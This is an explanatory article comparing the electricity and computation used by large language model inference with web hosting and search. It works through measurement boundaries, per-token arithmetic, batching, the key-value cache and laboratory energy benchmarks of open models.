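# The energy and computing needs of AI inference compared with conventional web hosting and internet services

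## How servers answer a request and how the energy is counted

AI inference means running a trained artificial-intelligence model to answer requests, for example when a chatbot writes a reply. Most of it happens in data centres, buildings full of networked computers that also store and send web pages, search results and video. Conventional web hosting became cheap largely because a server (a computer that responds to requests over a network) can send copies of the same finished page to a million readers. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, normally generates a new answer for each request, which takes far more computation than sending a copy. Companies are enlarging and redesigning data centres to supply that computation. Researchers disagree about how much electricity an answer takes, in good part because they count different things.

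### Four requests

The simplest request is for a page that already exists as a file. The browser sends the page's address in a short message, and the server fetches the file from its disk and sends it back (MDN's beginners' course for web developers, *Introduction to the server side*). Large sites add a content delivery network (CDN), which consists of groups of servers in many places that keep copies of pages close to readers. A store of such copies is called a cache.

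*Running Wikipedia on Bare Metal* (Mouzeli, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, describes the site's two core data centres in the United States and five caching sites. A request that reaches a caching machine passes through up to three programs there. The first handles encryption and limits excessive traffic, the second looks for the page in memory, and the third looks on disk. Over 90% of requests finish at this stage. An earlier set of slides, *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black* (Mouzeli, 2025), includes a real example in which a reader received a stored copy of an article that another machine had put together about 17 hours earlier.

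If the caching site has no copy, the request goes to a web server in a core data centre, which passes it to an application program that assembles the page. The program looks for the content it needs in its own machine's memory, then in a pool of memory that many servers share, and only then in the database. It puts what it finds into a template and returns the result. The caching site keeps a copy, so a page assembled once may serve thousands of people. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, pointed out that automated programs which collect pages in bulk benefit less from these copies, because they also visit pages that hardly anyone reads. Some pages, such as bank statements, are of no use to a second visitor.

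A web search takes still more work, though much of it happens before anyone types a query. Google's guide for site owners describes programs that download pages from across the web and an index of their contents, spread over thousands of computers. *Web Search for a Planet* (Barroso, Dean and Hölzle, 2003) is the classic account of how Google answered queries at the time, and it is still clear.

1. The system picks a nearby cluster of machines with room to spare, and a web server in that cluster takes charge of the query.
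2. Index servers, each group holding one slice of the index, look up every word of the query, find the documents that contain all of them and score each for relevance.
3. Document servers fetch the top documents and extract a title and a snippet of text from each.
4. Other machines check the spelling and choose advertisements, and the web server puts everything into one results page.

Barroso and colleagues wrote that few web services needed as much computation per request as search engines. In 2003, a search query read hundreds of megabytes of data on average. Even so, the search engine was finding and arranging text that people had already written.

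The fourth request is a question to a language model, which processes text as tokens. In its ruling on Google's search monopoly, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described a token as "a short word or small unit of language". On average, a token is somewhat shorter than an English word. The model predicts which token is likely to come next, using billions of numbers known as parameters or weights. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Inference uses the finished weights and continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

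Both jobs run mainly on accelerators, which are chips built to do many calculations in parallel. The graphics processing unit (GPU) is the best-known type, and Google also makes its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a question's path through Google's system in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. The question arrives at the edge of the company's network, much like a web request, and the network inside the data centre passes it to what they call an AI computer, which consists of one or more trays of accelerators attached to a host tray with ordinary processors and memory. Smaller models may also help, for instance by selecting the large model that will handle the question.

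The accelerators then process the question and work out a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the accelerators run the model again for the next one. In this basic scheme, a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds. If the next person asks something slightly different, the machines start over.

A single user action can also involve more than one of the four kinds of request. A Google search may now trigger an AI Overview, a summary generated by a version of Google's Gemini model running alongside the usual search systems. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may call a language model dozens of times, running searches and loading web pages between calls.

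### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A device that draws one watt uses one joule in a second and one watt-hour (Wh), or 3,600 joules, in an hour. A television that draws 100 watts uses one watt-hour in 36 seconds.

Energy is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh, a thousand watt-hours) on household bills and in terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours) in national statistics. News stories often give a data centre's power rather than its energy use. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses about 0.88 TWh, but few sites run at their full rating all the time, so the rating is a poor guide to how much energy a site actually uses.

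An operator can calculate the average energy per request by metering the machines for a day and dividing the total by the number of requests they handled. The result depends on which parts of the machine the meter covers. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026), a study of models on small computer boards, measured the power going into the whole board because the graphics processor and the central processor both work while the model takes in an image, and a meter on only one would miss the power used by the other.

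### One server, five answers

A hypothetical server with accelerators handles 20,000 chatbot requests an hour when busy. During those hours, the accelerators draw 4 kilowatts and the rest of the machine (ordinary processors, memory, fans) draws 2 kilowatts. The server is busy for eight hours a day, so it handles 160,000 requests a day. For the other sixteen hours, it idles and draws 3 kilowatts.

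Operators deliberately keep idle machines ready because requests come in waves, hardware fails, and people expect a quick reply at any hour. Ordinary websites also keep spare capacity. Wikipedia once stayed up when a single announcement brought it 800,000 requests a second, about six times its usual traffic. Utilisation is the share of a machine's capacity that does useful work over some period. For the invented server it is one third, if a busy hour counts as full use.

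The building also needs electricity for cooling and for converting the supply to the voltages that computers use. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Suppose the PUE is 1.25, so the building uses another quarter of a watt-hour for every watt-hour the servers use. Suppose also that making the server took about 11,700 kWh, or 8 kWh a day over a four-year life.

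| What the figure counts | Energy in a day | Energy per request |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, busy hours only | 32 kWh | 0.20 Wh |
| Whole server, busy hours only | 48 kWh | 0.30 Wh |
| Whole server, with idle hours | 96 kWh | 0.60 Wh |
| The same, with the building's overhead | 120 kWh | 0.75 Wh |
| The same, with manufacture | 128 kWh | 0.80 Wh |

The highest figure is four times the lowest, and all five are correct. A figure's measurement boundary is the list of equipment it covers. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, records whether each estimate includes the same five components: accelerators, the rest of the server, idle capacity, the building's overhead and manufacture. An entry can be "unknown" if the source doesn't specify what its figure includes.

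In this example, idle hours add more energy than anything else, but PUE doesn't show this. It counts the energy used by idle servers as computing energy, so a data center full of idle servers can still have an excellent PUE.

Elsworth and colleagues did not count the energy used by the user's phone or laptop or by the internet outside Google's own network, because Google does not control them. They left training for a separate study. Including it would mean spreading its energy over every request the model will ever answer, a number nobody knows in advance. The network and the user's device matter more in comparisons with web pages and video, because a figure that includes several minutes of a reader's screen use is not comparable with one that covers only the data centre.

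### One request, one token or one task

An energy figure also needs a functional unit, the piece of work it refers to, because the same server has different figures for different units. The hypothetical server uses 0.75 Wh per request. If the average reply is 300 tokens long, that is 0.0025 Wh, or 9 joules, per output token. If an agent needs 40 such requests to fix a bug in a program, it is 30 Wh per task.

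Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, argues that energy per prompt made sense as a measure while chatbots gave short answers, but that energy per completed task is becoming more useful. Comparisons with the web raise the same problem. If someone would otherwise run one search and open four pages to find an answer, a chatbot reply that settles the matter should probably be compared with the search and all four page views. If the person still opens the four pages to check the reply, the energy for those page views should be added to the chatbot's total.

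### The typical request and the extra request

Some requests use much more energy than others. If nine out of every ten requests to the invented server use 0.25 Wh and one, a long piece of analysis, uses 5.25 Wh, the mean is 0.75 Wh. The median, which is the middle value when the requests are sorted by energy use, is 0.25 Wh.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median for Google's chatbot because a few very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, can pull the mean far from the energy a typical prompt uses. That is a fair reason if the aim is to tell users about a typical prompt. But calculating the total energy requires multiplying the number of requests by the mean. Using the median instead would miss two thirds of the energy in this example. Google's method also works out an average for each model, ranks the models by it, and reports the average of whichever model served the middle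 prompt, which averages out the differences between prompts to the same model.

The average energy of a request differs from its marginal energy, which is the extra energy that one more request causes. The hypothetical server draws 3 kilowatts when idle and 6 when busy, so the requests in a busy hour add 3 kilowatt-hours. That is 0.15 Wh per request, or about 0.19 Wh if the building's overhead rises in proportion. The average, also including overhead, was 0.75 Wh.

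The smaller number is more accurate for one person asking one more question, but it is wrong for a million new users. They would add to demand in the busy hours, so the operator would have to buy more servers. Those servers would also sit idle at times, which would push the extra energy per request back towards the average. The same is true of web hosting, perhaps more so, because caching servers and network equipment stay on whether or not anyone is reading.

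### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers measure or estimate these quantities in several ways. Counting the arithmetic and memory traffic behind an answer can explain its energy use, though real machines fall short of the ideal by varying amounts. Laboratory tests measure openly available models running on known hardware. Their results are the easiest to check, but the test conditions may differ greatly from those of a busy commercial service. Operators can meter the real service, but they decide what to publish. Outsiders who model the same service have to guess its hardware and load. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka, Choukse and colleagues (2025) argue in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* that per-query figures mean little unless the reader knows what system produced them.

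The main evidence for agents is usage logs, which show how many tokens real work consumes, but estimating energy from them requires a per-token figure from another source. Construction records and grid applications show where companies are building and how much power they have requested, which is often more than they will use. National and global totals cover all data centres, which makes it hard to separate AI from other uses. Forecasts add assumptions about demand, chips and power supply, and older forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

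## Why a generated answer takes more computation than a web page

A server can assemble a web page once and then send a copy to each reader. A popular page has thousands of readers, so assembling it adds little work per reader. A generated answer nearly always has only one reader, so all the work of producing it goes into a single request. Producing the answer also takes far more work than assembling a page, because the model has to run again for every token.

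### Two operations per parameter

A language model consists mostly of large tables of weights. To process a token, the accelerator turns it into a list of several thousand numbers, then multiplies the list by one table after another through a series of layers.

Suppose a very small table turns a list of three numbers into a list of two. It has six weights. Each of the two results is a weighted sum of the three inputs, so the chip multiplies each weight by one input and adds the product to a running total. That makes six multiplications and six additions, or two operations for each weight. A table with a billion weights works the same way, which gives the rule:

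operations per token ≈ 2 × N

To generate a token, a language model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters therefore performs about 140 billion operations per token, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a hard arithmetic problem.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave an early statement of the rule. Its N excludes the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, and the paper adds a term that grows with the length of the text, because the model also compares each token with the ones before it. The added term is usually small. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives a formula for it, which comes to about 2.6 million operations per earlier token for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta. That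 adds less than 2% to the 140 billion operations after 900 tokens of text and doubles the count after about 53,000.

### Prefill and decode

The accelerator has the whole question from the start, so it can process all the question's tokens together in a phase called prefill. It then generates the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. This second phase is called decode.

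The two-operations rule holds in both phases, but the chip also has to fetch the weights from memory. An H100, the NVIDIA accelerator that many AI services use, has about 50 megabytes of fast on-chip cache, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. The weights therefore stay in separate memory beside the processor, and the chip rereads them on every pass. It can use each weight 500 times per reading when it processes a 500-token question. When it writes a reply for one user, it has to read all 70 gigabytes for each token and uses each weight only once per reading.

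Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts this into a formula for a model on a single chip:

time per decoding step = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

In this formula, p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, b is the number of requests it handles together, and C is the number of operations it can do per second. Reading the weights takes pN/B seconds and the arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds. The chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

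According to its published specifications, the H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second from memory and perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on one-byte numbers. Reading 70 gigabytes takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes again for every token, a single user can't get more than about 48 tokens per second from it. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) calculated the same limit in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*.

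Ordinary processors also have to wait for memory during decode. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives an example with weights stored in half a byte each, where decode needs four operations for every byte read. The processor could do 20 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it spends most of its time waiting.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the same pattern on real chips in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*. The arithmetic units were busier during prefill, and the memory was busier during decode. Some companies now run the two phases on different hardware for this reason. Ali and colleagues list three such designs from 2026: one from Amazon and Cerebras, one from NVIDIA, and one from Intel and SambaNova.

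### The key-value cache

When the model compares a new token with earlier ones, it needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. The key helps determine how relevant the earlier token is, and the value holds the information that token contributes. Neither changes after the accelerator computes it, so the accelerator keeps both in memory, in what is called the key-value cache.

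Without the cache, the accelerator would have to process the entire text again for every new token. For a 500-token question and a 400-token reply, that would mean processing 279,800 tokens instead of 900.

In exchange, the cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read it at every step. Its size per token of text is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token, a language model stores a key and a value for every key-value head in every layer. A head is one of several parallel units that compare tokens. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each key or value contains 128 numbers, so the model stores about 164 kilobytes per token at one byte per number. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, takes up about 21 gigabytes.

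Designers can shrink the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. Singh calculates that Llama 2 13B, an older and much smaller model without such sharing, needs two and a half times as much cache per token as Llama 3 70B. Even with sharing, a conversation twice as long needs twice the cache.

### Batching

Batching reduces the time that arithmetic units sit idle by giving them more work each time the chip reads a weight. If 64 people are waiting for replies, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all 64 before moving on to the next. Batching does more than any other technique to make chatbots affordable.

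In Erdil's formula, the time per step stays at pN/B as the batch grows, until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model's weights from memory. On an H100, this happens at a batch size of b = pC/(2B), or about 295 requests. Up to that point, each extra user adds almost no time. Beyond it, adding users slows every reply without reducing the GPU time per token.

This simple version leaves out the key-value cache. All the requests share the weights, but each has its own cache, so a bigger batch means more cache to read. Singh calculated that for Llama 3 70B, the chip reads as much cache as weights when each conversation reaches 427,000 tokens with one request, 13,400 with 32 and 1,700 with 256. Singh concludes that decode is "memory bound everywhere that matters". That seems right for conversations longer than a page or two, at least for models built like Llama 3 70B. A service that handled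 only very short exchanges in very large batches could be an exception.

Batching also needs enough people using the model at the same time. A popular chatbot has enough users, but a company that runs a private model for 50 employees usually doesn't, and someone running a model at home can only run a batch of one.

### Reading fewer bytes

An operator can also cut the number of bytes the chip reads per token, most simply by storing each weight less precisely. Models commonly use two bytes per weight, and rounding to one halves the number of bytes read for weights. On an H100 it also doubles the rate of arithmetic. Rounding too coarsely makes the answers worse, but one byte seems to do little harm. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) found that it cut the chips' energy use by about a quarter with little change in test scores. The saving was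 well under half, presumably because the chips also use energy for work other than reading weights.

A mixture-of-experts model reads fewer weights and does less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, which uses all its weights for every token. Most of its weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The weights used for a token are called active parameters, and N in the two-operations rule counts only these. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It therefore needs about 74 billion operations per token, roughly half as many as a dense model a tenth of its size.

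Mixture-of-experts models save less on memory reads than on computation when they serve many requests at once. One of the models that Wang and colleagues tested has 128 experts in a layer and uses 8 of them per token. With a single request, the chip reads only a sixteenth of the experts at each step. But different requests use different experts. If the experts for 64 requests were selected evenly and independently, the chip would have to read about 98% of them. Each expert would serve four requests on average, whereas each weight in a dense model would serve all 64. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs much larger batches to share each memory read among as many requests. The technical notes in *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) assume a batch of about 2,000 requests for one rack of recent accelerators.

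Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass, much as it processes a question during prefill. Suppose the small model predicts four tokens and the first three are right. The large model keeps those three and supplies the correct fourth, so it has produced four tokens while reading its weights only once. The computation spent on wrong predictions is wasted. This hardly matters with a small batch, because the arithmetic units would have been idle anyway, but the advantage shrinks as the batch grows.

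### A 70-billion-parameter model, worked through

This example uses a dense model with the same layout as Llama 3 70B and 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. The model runs on one H100 without speculative decoding. The user sends 500 tokens and gets a reply of 400 tokens, or about 300 words.

The two-operations rule gives 126 trillion operations for the 900 tokens, with 70 trillion for the question and 56 trillion for the reply. Prefill, which processes the question, takes 35 milliseconds at the chip's full speed. The arithmetic determines this time, because reading the weights once takes only 21 milliseconds.

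When the chip generates one answer at a time (batch size 1), it reads 70 gigabytes of model weights and an average of 0.1 gigabytes of cache from memory at each decoding step. The 400 steps take 8.4 seconds, during which the chip reads about 28 terabytes to produce roughly two kilobytes of text.

At batch size 64, each step reads the same weights plus 64 caches, a total of 77.3 gigabytes. A step takes 23.1 milliseconds instead of 20.9, so each user waits about 10% longer, but the chip produces 64 times as many tokens per step. The arithmetic takes only 4.5 milliseconds of each step. The data barely fits in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so an operator would probably spread the model over two or more chips.

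The research group Epoch AI gives the H100 chip's power rating as 700 watts. Including each chip's share of the rest of a standard eight-chip server raises the maximum to 1,275 watts per chip. Multiplying either figure by the chip time per answer gives the energy per answer.

| | Batch size 1 | Batch size 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per answer | 126 trillion | 126 trillion |
| Bytes read per decoding step | 70.1 GB | 77.3 GB |
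| Tokens per second during decode, all users | 48 | 2,770 |
| Chip time per answer, including prefill | 8.4 s | 0.18 s |
| Energy per answer, chip only | 1.6 Wh | 0.035 Wh |
| Energy per answer, with share of server | 3.0 Wh | 0.064 Wh |

Batching cuts the energy by a factor of 47 without reducing the number of operations. Processing the question accounts for more than half of the operations, but only a fifth of the energy at batch size 64 and less than half a percent of it at batch size 1. The operation count alone is therefore not enough to estimate either the total energy or how it is split between question and reply.

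### A small file for comparison

NGINX, which makes a widely used web server program, tested how fast a machine with two Intel Xeon E5-2699 v3 processors (36 cores in total) could send files. Over encrypted connections, the machine answered 1,239,624 requests per second for a one-kilobyte file and 733,745 for a ten-kilobyte file, about the size of a small image.

NGINX didn't report the power draw, but SPEC (2015), which publishes standard computer benchmarks, lists 287 watts at full load for a Dell server with the same two processors. That was a different machine doing different work, so the match is only approximate. Dividing 287 watts by 733,745 requests per second gives about 0.0004 joules per ten-kilobyte file, or about one ten-millionth of a watt-hour.

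Both the processors and the software are more than ten years old, so a newer measurement is a useful check. Red Hat (2026) tested a modern 32-core server that only moved data over a network. It drew 249 watts while moving 111 gigabits per second and 339 watts while moving 94. Red Hat suspects that the fans ran at full speed in the slower test. At those rates, moving ten kilobytes takes 0.0002 to 0.0003 joules. The test left out file requests and encryption, so the older figure of 0.0004 joules for the complete job still looks reasonable.

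### Operations and energy

To compare operations, the web request needs a count too. At the processors' basic speed of 2.3 billion cycles per second, 36 cores get through about 83 billion cycles a second, or roughly 113,000 per request. If each cycle counts as one operation, which is crude but good enough here, the comparison looks like this:

| | Ten-kilobyte file | Answer at batch size 64 | Ratio |
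|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 113,000 | 126 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Energy, whole server | 0.0004 J | 230 J | 590,000 |
| Energy per operation | 3.5 billionths of a joule | 1.8 trillionths of a joule | 1/1,900 |

Generating the answer takes about a billion times as many operations as serving the file, but only about 600,000 times as much energy. If the model processes one request at a time (batch size 1), the energy ratio rises to about 27 million.

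Most of the difference comes from how the two kinds of chip work. An ordinary processor core is designed to run many kinds of program. For every few operations, it has to fetch and decode instructions, predict which ones will come next and move data around, which together take far more energy than the arithmetic itself. An accelerator uses a single instruction to carry out a great many identical multiplications and additions on low-precision numbers. It is poorly suited to most other work, but these operations make up nearly all of a language model's computation. The H100 is also several years newer than the Xeons, which accounts for some of the gap.

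Claims that AI takes "a billion times more computing" than a web page can be roughly true and still be a poor guide to electricity use.

### What the counts leave out

The figure of 0.064 Wh is close to the best an H100 could do with this model and batch size. It assumes that the chip reads at full speed without pause and always has exactly 64 requests in progress. Even then, the chip reaches only about 35% of its peak arithmetic rate. Epoch AI thinks 10% is more typical and cites prices as evidence. At full utilisation, an H100 rented for $2 an hour could produce a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B for about 22 cents. Companies that ran the model for customers charged an average of $3.50 for the same number of tokens. Some of the difference is profit and other costs, so the prices are weak evidence for any exact figure, but they suggest that real services fall well short of the ideal. At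 10% of peak, the example answer would take about 0.23 Wh.

However, the calculation counts every chip at its maximum power. Epoch AI's own estimate assumes that servers draw about 70% of that, and using this figure would lower the result.

The example also leaves out idle machines and cooling. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that the total energy was about 1.7 times that of the active accelerators alone once the rest of the server, spare capacity and the building were included. If the model runs on several chips, the chips also have to exchange results in every layer, and they spend part of each step waiting for one another.

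The length of the reply, including hidden reasoning, matters more than any of these factors. If the model writes 4,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 400-token answer, decoding takes at least 11 times as much energy as it would for the answer alone.

The web figure is a best case too. NGINX's machine could open only about 10,000 new encrypted connections per second, so at full power each one would take about 0.03 joules, roughly 70 times as much as sending the file. Newer encryption software has reduced the energy per connection. Few web servers are nearly as busy as the one in the test. SPEC measured the Dell server drawing 51 watts when idle. If such a server handled 1,000 requests a second, each would take at least 0.05 joules, more than 100 times the benchmark figure.

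### Where the contrast weakens

Many chatbot services put the same instructions before every question, and the accelerator can keep the key-value cache for them instead of computing it again. If 400 of the 500 input tokens in the example were shared, the operations would fall from 126 trillion to 70 trillion. The energy at batch size 64 would fall by only about 16%, because prefill used a small part of that energy. Agents gain much more because they repeatedly send the same long context.

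A service could also store whole answers. If a thousand people ask exactly the same question and get the same reply, the model needs to run only once, and the other 999 requests are ordinary web traffic. This works for common factual questions, but not for a question about someone's own spreadsheet or the tenth message in a conversation.

Smaller models also narrow the gap. By the arithmetic in the worked example, an answer from a model with one billion parameters should take a few joules at batch size 64. Real systems can be much less efficient. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.6 joules per token for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, running one request at a time on an older accelerator. At that rate, a 400-token reply takes about 640 joules. Batching cut the energy per token by up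 to 87% in the paper's tests, which would still leave more than 80 joules per reply.

Serving a web page can take much more energy than serving a single small file. By the figures above, a page that consists of 100 ten-kilobyte files and needs a new connection takes about 0.07 joules. The 70-billion-parameter model's answer takes about 3,400 times as much, rather than 590,000 times. Some pages, such as a flight search or a report drawn from a large database, also need a lot of computing for each visitor. One core's share of the Dell server's power is about 8 watts, so a page that keeps a core busy for a full second takes about 8 joules, and the large model's answer takes about 29 times that. A very small model running on a well-filled accelerator could write its answer with less energy than the server uses to build such a page.

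## Laboratory measurements of open models

The calculations so far assume that chips run at their rated speed and power. Researchers can test this assumption by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on chips with power sensors. They can also change one factor at a time, such as batch size or reply length, and measure how much the energy use changes.

### An early comparison of tasks

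*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) measured the energy use of 88 models on ten tasks. The researchers ran each model on one GPU in a rented machine with eight NVIDIA A100s, the generation before the H100. Each model processed 1,000 inputs from each of three datasets, one input at a time, and the researchers repeated every run ten times. They counted the energy used by the GPUs, CPUs and memory.

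| Task | Mean energy per request |
|---|---|
| Text classification | 0.002 Wh |
| Image classification | 0.007 Wh |
| Text generation (ten tokens) | 0.047 Wh |
| Summarisation | 0.049 Wh |
| Image captioning | 0.063 Wh |
| Image generation | 2.9 Wh |

Classifying a text means choosing a label for it from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A general-purpose model can do this by generating the label as text, but it uses more energy than a model built for the task. One small model built for judging reviews caused 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide emissions per 1,000 texts, compared with 4.67 grams for BLOOMz-7B, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters. All the tests used the same electricity supply, so energy use also differed by a factor of about 15. Luccioni and colleagues questioned whether well-defined tasks such as web search and navigation need general-purpose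 models.

The text-generation figure, about 17 joules per token, is a poor guide to a modern chatbot's energy use. Each output was ten tokens, shorter than a typical sentence, and the total includes the power drawn by seven idle GPUs.

### Measuring a busy server

A company with many users would normally process requests in batches, so *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures servers under full load. It submits a large set of requests at once, waits until the batch reaches its maximum size, then records energy and tokens until the queue starts to run out.

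energy per answer = (energy in the busy period ÷ tokens in the busy period) × average tokens per answer

They leave out the beginning and the end of the run because the batches are smaller then, so each token takes more energy.

The benchmark counts only the energy used by the GPUs, because they account for 50–70% of the power that data centres set aside for this work, the same GPU is used in many different servers, and its built-in sensor requires no extra equipment. Chung and colleagues also estimated energy use by multiplying running time by the GPU's rated maximum power, as the worked example in the previous section did. These estimates were nearly always too high, in the worst case by a factor of 4.1.

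Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, applied the method to 46 models on NVIDIA's H100 chip and its successor, the B200. They tested 1,858 combinations of model, task, batch size and number of chips. In ordinary conversation, Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 0.15 joules per token on a B200. That is less than a hundredth of the 17 joules in the 2023 tests. Full batches, a newer chip and a narrower measurement boundary all contributed to the difference.

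Two other groups tested models under heavy load. In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) metered whole machines with four H100s each, including processors and memory, and found that the GPUs typically used over 60% of the energy. Yang and Armour tested the widest range of models, 86 in all, in October 2026 on six kinds of hardware, from a desktop graphics card to a server with eight H100s. They used questions from seven standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so that they could compare the models' energy use with the quality of their answers.

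The AI Energy Score, a rating scheme from the open-model host Hugging Face, measures GPU energy on H100s with one request at a time. Chung and colleagues object that this leaves the GPU underused and inflates the figures. Yang and Armour tested seven configurations on their eight-H100 server, both with one request at a time and with many at once. Single requests used 6.6 times as much energy per token on average, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5. Because the factor varies so much, a model that looks efficient in single-request tests could compare badly on a busy server. The single-request figure is more useful to someone who runs a model only for themselves.

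None of these tests can include the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, whose weights are secret, and all of them used NVIDIA chips. The tests also ran at full load, while a real service has idle hours. They are good evidence that changing the batch size, for example, changes energy use on a particular machine, but weaker evidence of how much energy any company's chatbot uses. Bahi multiplies GPU-only figures by 1.72 to account for the rest of the server and the building, but this ratio comes from Google's data and may not suit other operators.

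### Batch size

In the 2026 tests by Chung and colleagues, larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. For a Qwen programming model on one B200, the saving levelled off at batches of about 512 requests. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, kept becoming more efficient up to the largest batch that fitted into the memory of eight B200s. Niu and colleagues found that energy per token fell by a factor of two to three as batches grew from 32 to 1,024, even though much of the saving has already happened by 32.

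When Yang and Armour cut the load to a single request, the server produced tokens at one-eleventh the rate, but its power draw fell by only about a third, so each token took more energy.

Memory often limits how many requests a model can process at once (the batch size), so adding a chip can reduce the energy used per token. On one H100, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B left room for only 64 requests. On two, it could handle 2,048, and its lowest energy per token fell by 68%. But at a constant batch size, adding chips nearly always increased energy use.

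Large batches make users wait longer. Chung and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, used 44% less energy per reply when the operator accepted 77 milliseconds per token instead of using the fastest settings. That is still 13 tokens per second, faster than most people read, but someone waiting for a finished computer program would notice the difference more.

### When requests arrive

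In *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni report that changing the timing of requests can cut energy per request by up to a factor of 100. They sent 10,000 requests to Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 GPU, and most replies were 10 to 300 tokens long.

- With a standard programming library that handled one request after another, each request took 0.12 Wh.
- With server software that adds new requests to a running batch, and with random gaps between requests, it took 0.0096 Wh.
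- With the same software and a fixed gap of half a second, it took 0.0011 Wh.

Batching and the other improvements in the server software therefore account for a factor of 12.5, and regular timing for a further factor of roughly nine. Some of the saving may also come from lower precision, because the paper says in one place that the first test used two bytes per weight and in another that it used four.

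The lowest figure, 0.0011 Wh (about 4 joules), is hard to believe as a measure of all the energy the GPU used. Delavande and colleagues put their GPU's idle power at about 120 watts, so it would use 60 joules in half a second even when idle. Either the measurement left out most of the idle energy or the requests arrived much faster than one every half second. The factor of 12.5 is more plausible because it lies within the range that Yang and Armour measured for batching.

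Even if regular timing helps that much, an operator can't control when users send requests. It could hold requests and release them at even intervals, but the delay would suit overnight jobs better than conversations. The hundredfold saving is also relative to a server that never batches requests, so a company that already batches them would save far less.

### Long replies and reasoning

Wang and colleagues found that total energy rises in proportion to the length of the reply, so some models use more energy simply because their replies are longer. In the 2025 ML.ENERGY tests, replies from Mistral Large were on average 36% longer than those from Mixtral 8×7B, another model from the French company Mistral.

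Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the answer, have much longer outputs. Across the models in the 2026 tests, an average conversational reply took 184 joules (0.05 Wh) of GPU energy on B200s, while an answer to a graduate-level science question with reasoning took 4,625 joules (1.3 Wh), or 25 times as much. Qwen 3 32B did both jobs, so it shows where the difference comes from:

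| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Conversation | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The output was 11 times as long and each token took about twice as much energy, so the whole output took 23 times as much energy. Energy per token rose because longer texts fill more of the memory with key-value cache, leaving room for fewer simultaneous requests.

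That comparison changes both the questions and the use of reasoning. Yang and Armour ran 44 pairs of tests, using the same questions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning increased energy use by a factor of 3.7 on average. This is a better estimate of the effect of reasoning alone on test questions, which often lead to long answers even without it. The factor could be far higher for a simple question that would otherwise get a two-line reply.

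With reasoning on, the median score rose by 4.5 points out of 100, but eight of the 44 pairs scored lower, partly because of a limit on output length. With reasoning, 17% of answers reached the limit, compared with 3% without, and answers cut off before giving a result were marked wrong. When the researchers raised the highest limit from about 32,000 tokens for four models, scores on a mathematics competition improved by 7 to 25 points, but energy use rose by up to a factor of 6.1. Tokens near the end of these long outputs took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning.

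An operator can often get nearly as good results without reasoning. In each of the three size classes that Yang and Armour compared, at least one model with reasoning switched off came within five points of the best score while using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. Whether the higher score justifies the extra energy depends on the task, since saving energy on a hard mathematical problem is of little use if the answer is wrong.

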